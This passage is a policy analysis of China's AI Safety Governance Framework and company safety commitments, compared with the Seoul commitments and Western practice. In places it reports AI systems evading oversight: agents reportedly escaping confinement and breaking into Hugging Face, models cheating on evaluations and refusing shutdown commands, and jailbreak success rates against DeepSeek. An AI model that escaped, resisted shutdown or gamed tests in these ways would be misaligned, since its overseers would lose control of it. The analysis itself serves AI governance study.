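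Two of the 26 entries clearly describe catastrophic risk. The misuse of AI to make weapons is listed under real-world risks. AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" is the last item on the list, under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work, fertility and education. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called this a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That is fair compared with TC260's requirements of February 2024, which had a single sentence on such dangers, but the two entries are a small part of the document.

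TC260 named at least one technical countermeasure for every risk, and a table at the end matches them up. The matching is loose, with one instruction, to adopt secure development standards, listed for bias, theft of the model, unreliable output and deliberate attacks. The framework also sets out ten governance measures, mostly for officials and industry bodies. They include registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". This is one of the few proposals in 1.0 aimed at the most powerful systems whatever their use, but TC260 did not specify the threshold. The last part gives advice to four groups, from developers to the general public.

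Framework 2.0 keeps this plan. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, Jiang (2025) reports that the drafters attribute the revision to advances "beyond expectation". These advances are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small but capable open models that make AI easier to run. SESEC identifies a new category of "derivative" risks, which covers effects on society and the environment such as job losses and energy demand. The practical advice now covers AI systems from development to daily use and, by Geopolitechs' count, consists of more than thirty measures.

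The table compares the two versions on five subjects. The wording of 1.0 comes from TC260's English text, and the wording of 2.0 comes from the passages that Sheehan and Singer and Jiang quote. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

| Subject | Framework 1.0 (9 September 2024) | Framework 2.0 (15 September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI may greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons, with an account of how models acquire the knowledge |
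| Loss of control | Future AI may obtain resources, copy itself and try "to seize control from humans" | The same danger, possibly after a sudden "leap" in intelligence; human control heads a new list of principles |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in one model pass to others built on it; open-source release is a remedy for supply problems | The same flaws spread further, and it becomes "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'" |
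| Jobs | AI may change "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" | "A significant decline in demand for traditional labor" |
| Content control | False or harmful output threatens "ideological security"; TC260 calls for labels on AI output | Still a central concern, with more on labels, tracing and the detection of deepfakes |

TC260 also began to treat catastrophe as a category of its own. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on how governments should prepare for AI disasters, quotes the Framework's call for "consensus-based guidelines for addressing catastrophic risks". The paper does not specify which version it is quoting, but the word "catastrophic" never appears in the English text of 1.0, so the phrase probably comes from 2.0. TC260 was therefore willing to name catastrophic risk in 2.0, though it called for guidelines that others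 had yet to write.

### Weapons knowledge, from risk to remedy

In Framework 1.0, TC260 warned that people without training might be able to make weapons of mass destruction. In 2.0 the drafters explained how this could happen. According to Jiang, they noted that developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basic science behind nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They also cited retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up documents while composing an answer. Terrorists could use either to learn how to design and build a weapon. Sheehan and Singer call this "perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment" by the Chinese government that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with military uses during training.

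The remedy is worded almost the same way in both versions. Developers should "ensure exclusion of sensitive data" on these weapons from training. In the table at the end of 1.0, TC260 lists this as a measure against poisoned training data and data leaks, not weapons misuse. The measures it lists against weapons misuse are keeping each AI system within its intended functions and getting better at tracing who ends up using it.

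An inspector could not check whether a developer had followed the training-data instruction, because TC260 did not say which data count as sensitive, and much of the relevant biology and chemistry is in ordinary textbooks. TC260 also did not set a test of the finished model, such as a set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous and a maximum number that the model may answer. It knows how to write such tests, since its 2024 requirements for chatbots set exact minimums for filtering and refusals. A comparable rule for weapons would need more care, because publishing the questions could help an attacker, but regulators could keep the questions secret and publish only the pass mark.

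The remedy also fails to cover some of the routes to a weapon that the drafters describe. Removing documents from the training data does not stop a system from finding them later by searching. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the material its developer left out, and the developer cannot trace what that person does with it. For open models, the drafters proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer found the countermeasures on open models "unsatisfying".

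### Loss of control, from risk to remedy

Framework 1.0 uses "loss of control" in two senses. In the entry on economic and social risks, it means a malfunction, as when a fault or an attack makes a self-driving car or a medical system behave dangerously. In the last entry of the taxonomy, it means the scenario that worries many AI researchers, in which a system becomes "self-aware", copies itself and competes with people for power.

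TC260's one technical measure for that scenario was that government departments, critical infrastructure and other sectors that affect public safety should equip their AI systems with "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". This is a sensible precaution against malfunctions, but it applies only to AI systems used in those sectors. It would not cover an experimental model inside a developer's laboratory, however capable the model became. Elsewhere in 1.0, TC260 advised organisations in key sectors to keep AI under human control and to be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident.

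Framework 2.0 is more specific. Its appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, which developers should build in at "critical stages" so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", Framework 2.0 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker usually means a mechanism that halts a process automatically when it passes a set limit. One-click control presumably means a single command with which a person can stop the system or take it over.

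These remedies are easier to check than the one for weapons. An inspector can ask a company to list the decisions that need a person's approval, search the records for cases where nobody gave it, and test the button. The wording Sheehan and Singer quote still leaves the company to decide which stages are critical and what should trip the breaker. One company could stop its system after a single unauthorised action and another only after a hundred, and both could claim to comply.

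A successful test of the button would also be weak evidence that it works in the worst case. The framework describes an AI system that gathers outside resources and reproduces itself. Shutting down the original would not stop the copies, and a system that stops on command during a drill may behave differently when it has a reason to resist. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its breaker. Circuit breakers are therefore a reasonable safeguard against malfunctions and against AI that does not try to evade its operators. Developers would also need ways to detect deception and to limit what a system can access if they want to guard against deliberate evasion.

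### Grading by intelligence, use and scale

TC260's Framework 1.0 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses. Version 2.0 instead grades risk, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

The factors are hard to combine. A translation app on a hundred million phones has enormous scale but usually low stakes. A program that balances a city's electricity supply may have a single operator and modest intelligence, but its failure could be far worse. The drafters kept the scheme general and asked each sector's regulators to adapt it. Sheehan and Singer describe the result as "a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on the subject, which SESEC lists as a method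 for classifying and grading AI *applications*.

How regulators combine the three scores matters a good deal for catastrophic risk, because two of the three factors measure how a system is used after release. A new model that only its developer's staff can reach has few users and no commercial application, so it could score low on both, however intelligent it is. Yet some dangers arise before release. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, says that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their confines and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Regulators will catch a highly capable unreleased model if they assign each system the highest of its three scores, but they might miss it if they average them.

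### From the Framework to binding rules

In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that listed the existing and future standards needed to put the Framework into practice. Concordia AI named the inclusion of frontier risks in these plans as one of that quarter's main developments.

The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows how far it binds companies. GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z a guidance document. By this measure, labels for AI-generated content made the most progress. In Framework 1.0, TC260 had asked for "explicit and implicit labels", meaning notices that people can see and markers hidden in a file. Sheehan and Singer report that labelling standards from the January plan were in force by October 2025. The main one is mandatory and took effect on 1 September 2025. It helps against fraud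 and rumour and helps the authorities trace content, but it does not address weapons or loss of control.

TC260 also turned its requirements for generative AI services into a national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but developers can hardly avoid it because of the CAC's checks before release. The Georgetown translators of the TC260 text doubted that officials could enforce its stricter measures amid "cutthroat competition" between Chinese developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that, like the drafts, the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and not with emerging frontier risks.

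A week after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 published practice guidelines for AI emergencies, which explain how to classify, grade and respond to AI incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, but that the same procedures and lines of communication could later be used in a catastrophe. That is a fair point, since bureaucracies tend to handle unprecedented disasters with the reporting systems they already have, but it is not evidence that the drafters had such a disaster in mind.

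By the end of 2025, the binding rules that grew out of the Framework dealt with content, and none had come from its passages on catastrophic risk. The domestic-control reading predicts this, but one would also expect it of any regulator that starts with the problems it knows how to measure, since checking a label is much easier than measuring whether a model could help to build a weapon. The order of the rules alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

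Policy changed somewhat in 2026 with the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. In May the CAC, the industry ministry and the state economic planner issued a policy that, according to The Standard, names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. Developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The last point closely resembles the opening principle of the appendix to Framework 2.0, though this does not prove that officials took it from there.

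TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report's eleven threats, most of which are everyday failures such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools, and errors that spread from one system to the next. The report also recommends limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to step in, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about loss of human control.

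The most important item, a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, is still being drafted, according to The Standard. Tse says it would be the first in the world. It would bind developers to at least part of what the Framework recommends on loss of control. But if the drafters take "operational loss of control" to mean only an agent that deletes the wrong files, a company could meet the standard without preparing for a system that resists correction. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, seemed to have the harder case in mind on 1 September 2026, when she called for vigilance over advanced models that get around test environments and attack real systems outside them.

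These standards have made no comparable progress on weapons knowledge. No commentator on them reports that a model must pass a test before release to show that it gives little help with biological or chemical weapons.

### The 2026 edition

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters, who again worked under the CAC's guidance. The framework still moves from classified risks to technical responses to governance measures. The most detailed account outside China is OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary that says 26 organisations took part.

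The new edition covers agents and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that AI controls, separately. OhmyNews cites Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, who sees this as the main step beyond 2.0 because an agent's calculations can now directly affect the physical world. Under an appendix on managing agents over their whole life, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve risky operations, and at the end withdraw the agent's credentials and shut down any leftover processes. OhmyNews compares this to a firm hiring, supervising and dismissing staff.

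An auditor could check most of these steps, such as whether every agent has an identity, whether a person approved each risky operation, and whether old credentials still work. The steps are aimed at ordinary business, but they also bear on the worst case, because a system trying to escape control would need accounts, permissions and somewhere to run. The drafters also moved from hypothetical scenarios to reported events, analysing cases in which models cheated on evaluations and refused commands to shut down.

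The political content grew as well. Version 2.0 still lists export controls among the inherent risks. Its principles for trustworthy AI begin with human control and now include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The framework can therefore serve as both a manual for engineers and a complaint about American policy, so foreign readers have to judge it passage by passage.

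### For readers at home or abroad?

Sheehan and Singer say that one of the main questions about the Framework is who it was written for, because a text for Chinese ministries and companies is more likely to reflect what Chinese policy experts think and what regulators will do next.

There is good evidence that the framework addressed a foreign audience. Both 1.0 and 2.0 appeared with official English translations. Version 1.0 was tied to the Global AI Governance Initiative and called for an AI institution within the United Nations and a stronger voice for developing countries, two regular themes of Chinese diplomacy. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily introduced 2.0 to English readers as a guide for the whole world, in an article headlined *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). In September 2026, when reporters asked about warnings from American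 AI researchers, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun pointed to Framework 3.0, released the day before, as part of his answer, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

The way the Framework was released suggests that it is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. The CAC has launched every edition during the annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. At the UN General Assembly a week after the 2025 launch, China promoted a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI. Domestic work also followed quickly, with a plan for standards after four months and a call for drafters of the grading standard after ten days. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is mainly domestic, and that abroad it offers an example to other countries without laying the groundwork for any particular agreement. Geopolitechs similarly expects the CAC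 to concentrate on domestic rules while a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, speaks for China abroad.

The framework's domestic audience is a reason to take it more seriously, but does not show that every passage was meant equally seriously. The sections on labels were clearly written for Chinese companies, because a binding rule followed. The best evidence on whether the sections on catastrophic risk were meant seriously is the way Chinese experts explained them to Chinese readers.

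Wang Yingchun is a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published its own risk framework for advanced models. He wrote a commentary on Framework 2.0 for the CAC's website. Jiang reports that Wang saw a "major leap" in the framework, from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Wang says the aim is to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. He lists human survival alongside the party's usual concerns without suggesting that it outranks them.

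Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, went further in a Chinese-language commentary, counting the discussion of extreme risks among the most important changes in version 2.0 of the Framework. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, he wrote that it had "brought the existential risks that AI might bring" into policymaking. He gave weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour as examples. Hong also praised the Framework for following international practice on labels and tracing, and presented it as a "China solution" for the world. He evidently thought the same document could serve diplomacy and take human survival seriously.

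These commentaries are stronger evidence than an English summary would be. The regulator let a writer on its own website tell Chinese officials and companies that AI could endanger humanity's survival, and it did not need to do that to impress foreigners. But neither man speaks for the leadership. Wang's laboratory works on frontier safety, so he had reason to notice those passages, and Sheehan and Singer caution that such explainers are "not a perfect proxy" for what regulators will do. A speaker interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 took Framework 2.0 as one sign that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but said officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it."

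## The company safety commitments and what the companies did

China had no binding rules on catastrophic risk, so its developers mostly decided for themselves whether to check new models for it. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies promised to test their models and manage the risks. Sixteen developers, only one of them Chinese, had made similar promises in Seoul seven months earlier. The text of the Seoul promises and the conduct of the developers that made them offer a standard for judging the Chinese companies.

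### Six promises and seventeen signatories

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) consist of a preamble and six commitments. The signatories of this alliance (AIIA) promised to:

1. set up a safety team under a named leader, define "realistic" risk baselines, take suitable precautions when releasing open-source models, and manage risk from development through to use;
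2. have specialists red-team each model, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses, before they release or update it;
3. guard training data against tampering, and encrypt business data and users' uploads;
4. monitor hardware and software, run regular penetration tests and prepare for emergencies;
5. disclose their safety measures and tell the public what each model can do, where it fails and what risks it carries;
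6. carry out and publish research on frontier safety, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

The commitments do not mention weapons, and their only reference to loss of control is the phrase "uncontrollable elements". The second commitment includes red-teaming, which a company could use to look for dangerous abilities, but the priorities it lists are a large model's reasoning and its reliability in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

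Six signatories were large internet, cloud and hardware companies or their affiliates: Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were start-ups that built large language models. Megvii, SenseTime, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm were older AI companies, known for image recognition, speech and business software. The security company 360 also signed, as did two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

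Some strong developers, including Moonshot and StepFun, did not sign the commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, named Moonshot beside DeepSeek as the maker of a model that competed with OpenAI's o1. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo personally signed a July 2025 statement by Chinese and Western experts, which warned that future AI might deceive people and escape their control (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). By then, five more companies had joined the commitments: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. A text that has to suit phone makers as well as DeepSeek will probably be general, which may partly explain what it omits about the most advanced models.

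### A pledge drafted by the state

The companies signed the commitments but did not draft them. CAICT, the research academy of the industry ministry MIIT, drafted and released the text through AIIA, according to CAICT's 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. Singer thinks this government backing gives the commitments more weight than a purely private pledge, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities.

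He also points to a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials issued recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on industry self-discipline. These became a basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes, which took effect in March 2022 and January 2023. Companies had in effect agreed to some of the content before officials made it compulsory. If comparable rules followed the December 2024 commitments by two to three years, they would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

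The precedent is less encouraging about catastrophic risk, because a pledge can only foreshadow rules on subjects it covers. CAICT is already leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, with requirements on organisation, procedures and risk control that closely match the first commitment. A future regulation could easily require companies to have a safety team and keep records of their tests. But the signatories never endorsed the idea behind a rule that would forbid releasing a model able to help with a biological weapon.

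### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The core of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was a limit on release. Suppose a developer decides it would be intolerable for its model to give an untrained person real help with a biological weapon. Under the commitments, it should publish that threshold, explain how it chose it, and test how close each model has come. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and judges what risk remains. It may continue to develop or release the model only if the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard is enough, the signatories promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the wording of the UK government's press release.

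The table sets the two texts side by side.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most advanced | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones |
| What to test for | "Severe and novel threats" | Safety, security and reliability, including in fields such as medicine and finance |
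| When to test | Before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training | Before release or update |
| Limits | Thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines |
| If a model reaches a limit | A set procedure; in the extreme, no development or deployment | Procedures for reducing risk, without a duty to stop |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights, including from insiders | Protection of training data, users' data, hardware and software |
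| Open-source release | No separate provision | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Disclosure | A published safety framework and reports on how the company applies it | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Outside checks | An account of what part outsiders play, if any | "Oversight of all stakeholders", without a method |
| Deadline | The summit in France, February 2025 | None |

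Singer stresses the similarities. Both groups promised to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and make specific people responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and he infers that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He sees a familiar pattern in which China issues its own version of an idea before joining the international one. For example, it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

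If Singer is right about where the Chinese text came from, its drafters had read the Seoul paragraphs on thresholds and left them out. He suggests their reasons were economic. The government was promoting AI to raise growth, and after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic it did not want to appear to be restricting the industry again. That is plausible, but it would mean the drafters put growth ahead of the one measure in the Seoul text that could have stopped a dangerous release. The Chinese version is stronger on data and infrastructure. It also has a line on open-source models, which the Seoul text lacks, although several Seoul signatories release such models.

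The Chinese commitments also had no deadline, so a signatory could always say that it was still working on them. With the Seoul commitments, anyone could check in February 2025 whether a signatory had published a safety framework.

### Baselines and thresholds

"Risk baselines" are the closest the Chinese commitments come to thresholds, which are levels of danger at which somebody has to act. In computer security, though, a baseline is usually a minimum level of protection that every system must have, so a company can meet every baseline and still release a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

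CAICT uses the word in the first sense. It advises companies to set a safety baseline when they design a model, so that common security requirements and entry standards apply throughout the model's life. Its separate discussion of "risk criteria" is close to the Seoul idea, because it covers how much risk a company will accept, and CAICT also says that for frontier risks these criteria determine how the business develops.

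In a report published thirteen months after the signing, CAICT cites Alibaba as an example of red lines in general. Alibaba's requirements concern personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, CAICT cites an American example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. CAICT organised the Chinese commitments, so it had a good reason to feature a Chinese company's criteria for frontier risk if it knew of any.

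Chinese institutions were able to write risk thresholds. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to guide developers of general-purpose models. According to Concordia AI, it sets red lines and early warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It covers most of what the Seoul signatories were supposed to write. But it bound no company, and Concordia AI's praise for it is an assessment of its own work.

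### The Chinese companies that signed both

Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments. The organisers had approached others before the summit, and Singer warns against reading their absence as a lack of interest. In January 2025, he hoped that more of them would sign at the Paris summit the following month.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments after the summit. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that organisations were last added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. CAICT counted 20 signatories in September 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent were not among them, so the largest Chinese developers accepted the domestic promises but did not commit to risk thresholds.

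Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, which let outsiders check whether they complied. AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Singer, who had been the analyst most hopeful about convergence in January, was one of the article's three writers and was now reporting that it had failed.

### Did DeepSeek stay away from a second round?

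The same article describes a second round of Chinese commitments at the Shanghai conference of July 2025, from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". If DeepSeek had signed in 2024 and refused a year later, after becoming famous, it would suggest that the company had become less interested in safety. A reader objected that the second round was only a plan for further work, which no company could yet have signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just published accounts of how they were carrying out the first round's commitments.

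Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT and is secretary-general of AIIA, presented CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) on 26 July, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank. They issued it in the name of the members of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The framework has no list of companies, so DeepSeek was absent only in the sense that every company was. It restates the first five of the earlier commitments, revises the sixth and adds a seventh on international cooperation, which makes it a set of commitments rather than a work plan.

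CAICT reports that 18 companies published accounts of their safety work in July 2025 but does not name them, so this does not confirm the claim that DeepSeek was one of them.

The change to the sixth commitment is more relevant to catastrophic risk than the argument over signatures. The new version calls on companies to study how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent its abuse in high-risk settings, which could include weapons. Concordia AI read this as slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, though without a definition of the risks. The revision also removed the sentence about agents and robots, which contained the text's only reference to loss of control, the phrase "uncontrollable elements".

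The Chinese and English versions of the preamble also differ. In the Chinese version, promises of self-discipline are the key to winning "社会信任" (the trust of society), while in the English version CnAISDA printed beside it, they win "the trust of the international community". The sponsors evidently wanted the same promises to reassure both audiences. This fits the diplomatic reading of Chinese AI safety but does not exclude a domestic purpose.

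### What the companies disclosed

CAICT began to collect accounts of the companies' safety work in March 2025, three months after the signing, and published them on a website in July. It counted 43 typical practices from 18 companies and grouped them under the six commitments. The practices included safety team structures, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency arrangements.

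The organiser went back to the companies to ask what they had done, which suggests it wanted more than a list of names for a press release. But the 18 companies described only 43 practices, an average of fewer than two and a half each, when one practice per company under each of the six commitments would have made 108. Concordia AI, which usually looks for signs of progress, called the entries "relatively generic" and found little detail in them about any individual company.

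Nobody had independently checked the companies' disclosures. CAICT says that future testing, in controlled trials or with third parties, could ensure that the disclosures are true and that the companies' measures work. It also says that AI safety in a large company usually belongs to one business department, which has trouble coordinating the engineers, lawyers and researchers it needs. The first commitment, to set up a safety team, is therefore easy to meet on paper. An outsider would learn more from knowing whether the team has ever delayed a product, but the practices CAICT lists don't include a delay.

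CAICT and AIIA run a test, the AI Safety Benchmark, with more than 30 organisations. It uses over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. It first covered forbidden content, data security and social ethics, and a new version in 2025 has five parts, one of them on frontier risks. The benchmark could become the check that the commitments lack if CAICT published each signatory's score on the frontier part.

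### Published safety frameworks

A company safety framework is a developer's public plan that names dangerous capabilities and says what the developer will do if a model reaches them. Publishing one was the Seoul signatories' main promise, and it is easy to check for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) grades eight leading developers on safety. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in finding fault with the companies, but it applies the same criteria to all of them.

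At the end of 2025 it had found no published framework from Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, while all five Western developers had one. The assessments of how far these developers carried out their frameworks come from a companion page, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Published safety framework, late 2025 |
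|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | | Yes; substantially carried out, by its own account |
| OpenAI | Signed | | Yes; work in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | | Yes; extent unclear |
| Meta | Signed | | Yes; extent unclear |
| xAI | Signed | | Yes; substantially carried out, by its own account |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed | Signed | None found |
| DeepSeek | | Signed | None found |
| Alibaba | | Signed | None found |

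DeepSeek and Alibaba had not promised to publish a framework, so they broke no commitment by not publishing one. Zhipu had promised to publish one by February 2025.

Zhipu may have had more rules than it published. The Future of Life Institute reports that Zhipu had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff working on safety, in three teams whose scope it preferred not to disclose. It also had a written policy to notify a regulator promptly if tests showed that a model had passed its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company in that case. Zhipu's policy suggests that a Chinese developer can accept the idea of a threshold, and that it sees the government as the party to tell when a model passes one. The Seoul signatories also agreed to share sensitive details with their home governments, but in addition to reporting publicly. Since Zhipu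 has not published the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it concerns weapons, political content or something else.

### How well Western companies kept their word

Having a document is a low standard. The Seoul signatories also agreed that companies should explain how they set their thresholds, and that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. The Future of Life Institute found that the Western frameworks mostly described dangerous abilities without tying them to particular test results. Anthropic had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but acknowledged being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". OpenAI did not explain how it defined its own.

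Meta was the clearest about consequences. It would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable one of its catastrophic scenarios, and it would not release a model that could contribute significantly to one without uniquely enabling it. Meta kept the details of the scenarios private for security reasons.

Only xAI relied on numerical limits. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, the same proportion as in TC260's refusal test for Chinese chatbots. Its other limit was much weaker, allowing any dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. xAI also stated that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh a risk found with one benchmark.

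OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in 2025 shows how a capability threshold works in practice. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the GPT-5 Thinking model had reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, staff then described the safeguards in a report and outside testers tried to defeat them. OpenAI released the model with the safeguards in place. CAICT describes OpenAI's framework as permitting only models of medium risk or lower, which is stricter than what OpenAI did. Such thresholds usually lead to extra safeguards and seldom to a cancelled product, so a Chinese company could adopt one without giving up its best models.

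Outside the leading companies, compliance was patchy. In its November update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which independent experts write for governments, counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a summary of the same findings, notes that implementation "can be mixed". Compliance with earlier promises also varied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores companies on the eight commitments they made to the American government in 2023, based on their public disclosures. It gives OpenAI the highest score, 83 per cent, and finds wide differences among the rest.

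These counts allow a rough comparison. Assume that the number of frameworks was exactly 12 and that Seoul signatories wrote all of them. Then 8 of the 20 signatories had none. Three of the eight were Chinese and five were not, so most of the companies that broke this promise came from other countries. On the other hand, 12 of the 17 non-Chinese signatories had kept it and none of the three Chinese ones had. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese companies would fall among the eight would be:

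(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18) = 336 ÷ 6,840, or about 5 per cent.

This makes luck an unlikely explanation, though three companies are too few to be sure. It also doesn't show that the Chinese companies cared less about catastrophe. All three were start-ups with less money than Google or Microsoft, and they worked in a country where developers answer to officials before the public.

The ranking in the Future of Life Institute index supports the same conclusion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came out well ahead of xAI, Meta and the three Chinese developers, which all had major gaps in how they disclosed risk assessments and protected whistleblowers. The largest difference in the index was therefore between three American companies and a group that included two other American companies. The index also criticised the leaders, noting for instance that Anthropic's latest risk assessment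 did not include a trial of whether its model helps people to do dangerous things.

### What outside testers found

A safety framework is a plan, and a company without one might still build safe models. Tests by outsiders are more direct evidence of safety. Some measure what a model can do, such as answering hard questions about viruses, and a high score shows that the model needs safeguards. Others measure how well those safeguards hold when someone tries to misuse the model, and a low score shows that its developer did not provide enough protection.

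The Shanghai AI Laboratory used its July 2025 framework to test 18 leading Chinese and foreign models against its red lines and early warning indicators. It reported that none had crossed a red line, although some had passed the early warning points. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used testing software from the British AI safety institute, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark saw its work as converging with British and American evaluations. This is good evidence that Chinese and Western testers had come to share a view of the dangers and how to measure them. But the laboratory is a research body, and no model's release depended on its report.

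Concordia AI then began regular monitoring. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, which measured risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. One reason Concordia AI gave for the project was that developers assess their own models without a common standard or independent verification, a criticism that applies equally to Western companies. In July 2026 Concordia AI launched a second version at the Shanghai conference and reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

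In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

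The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls against Chinese technology, so it had a motive to find fault. Political bias is a less convincing explanation for its findings, however, because a Chinese evaluator found similar weaknesses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

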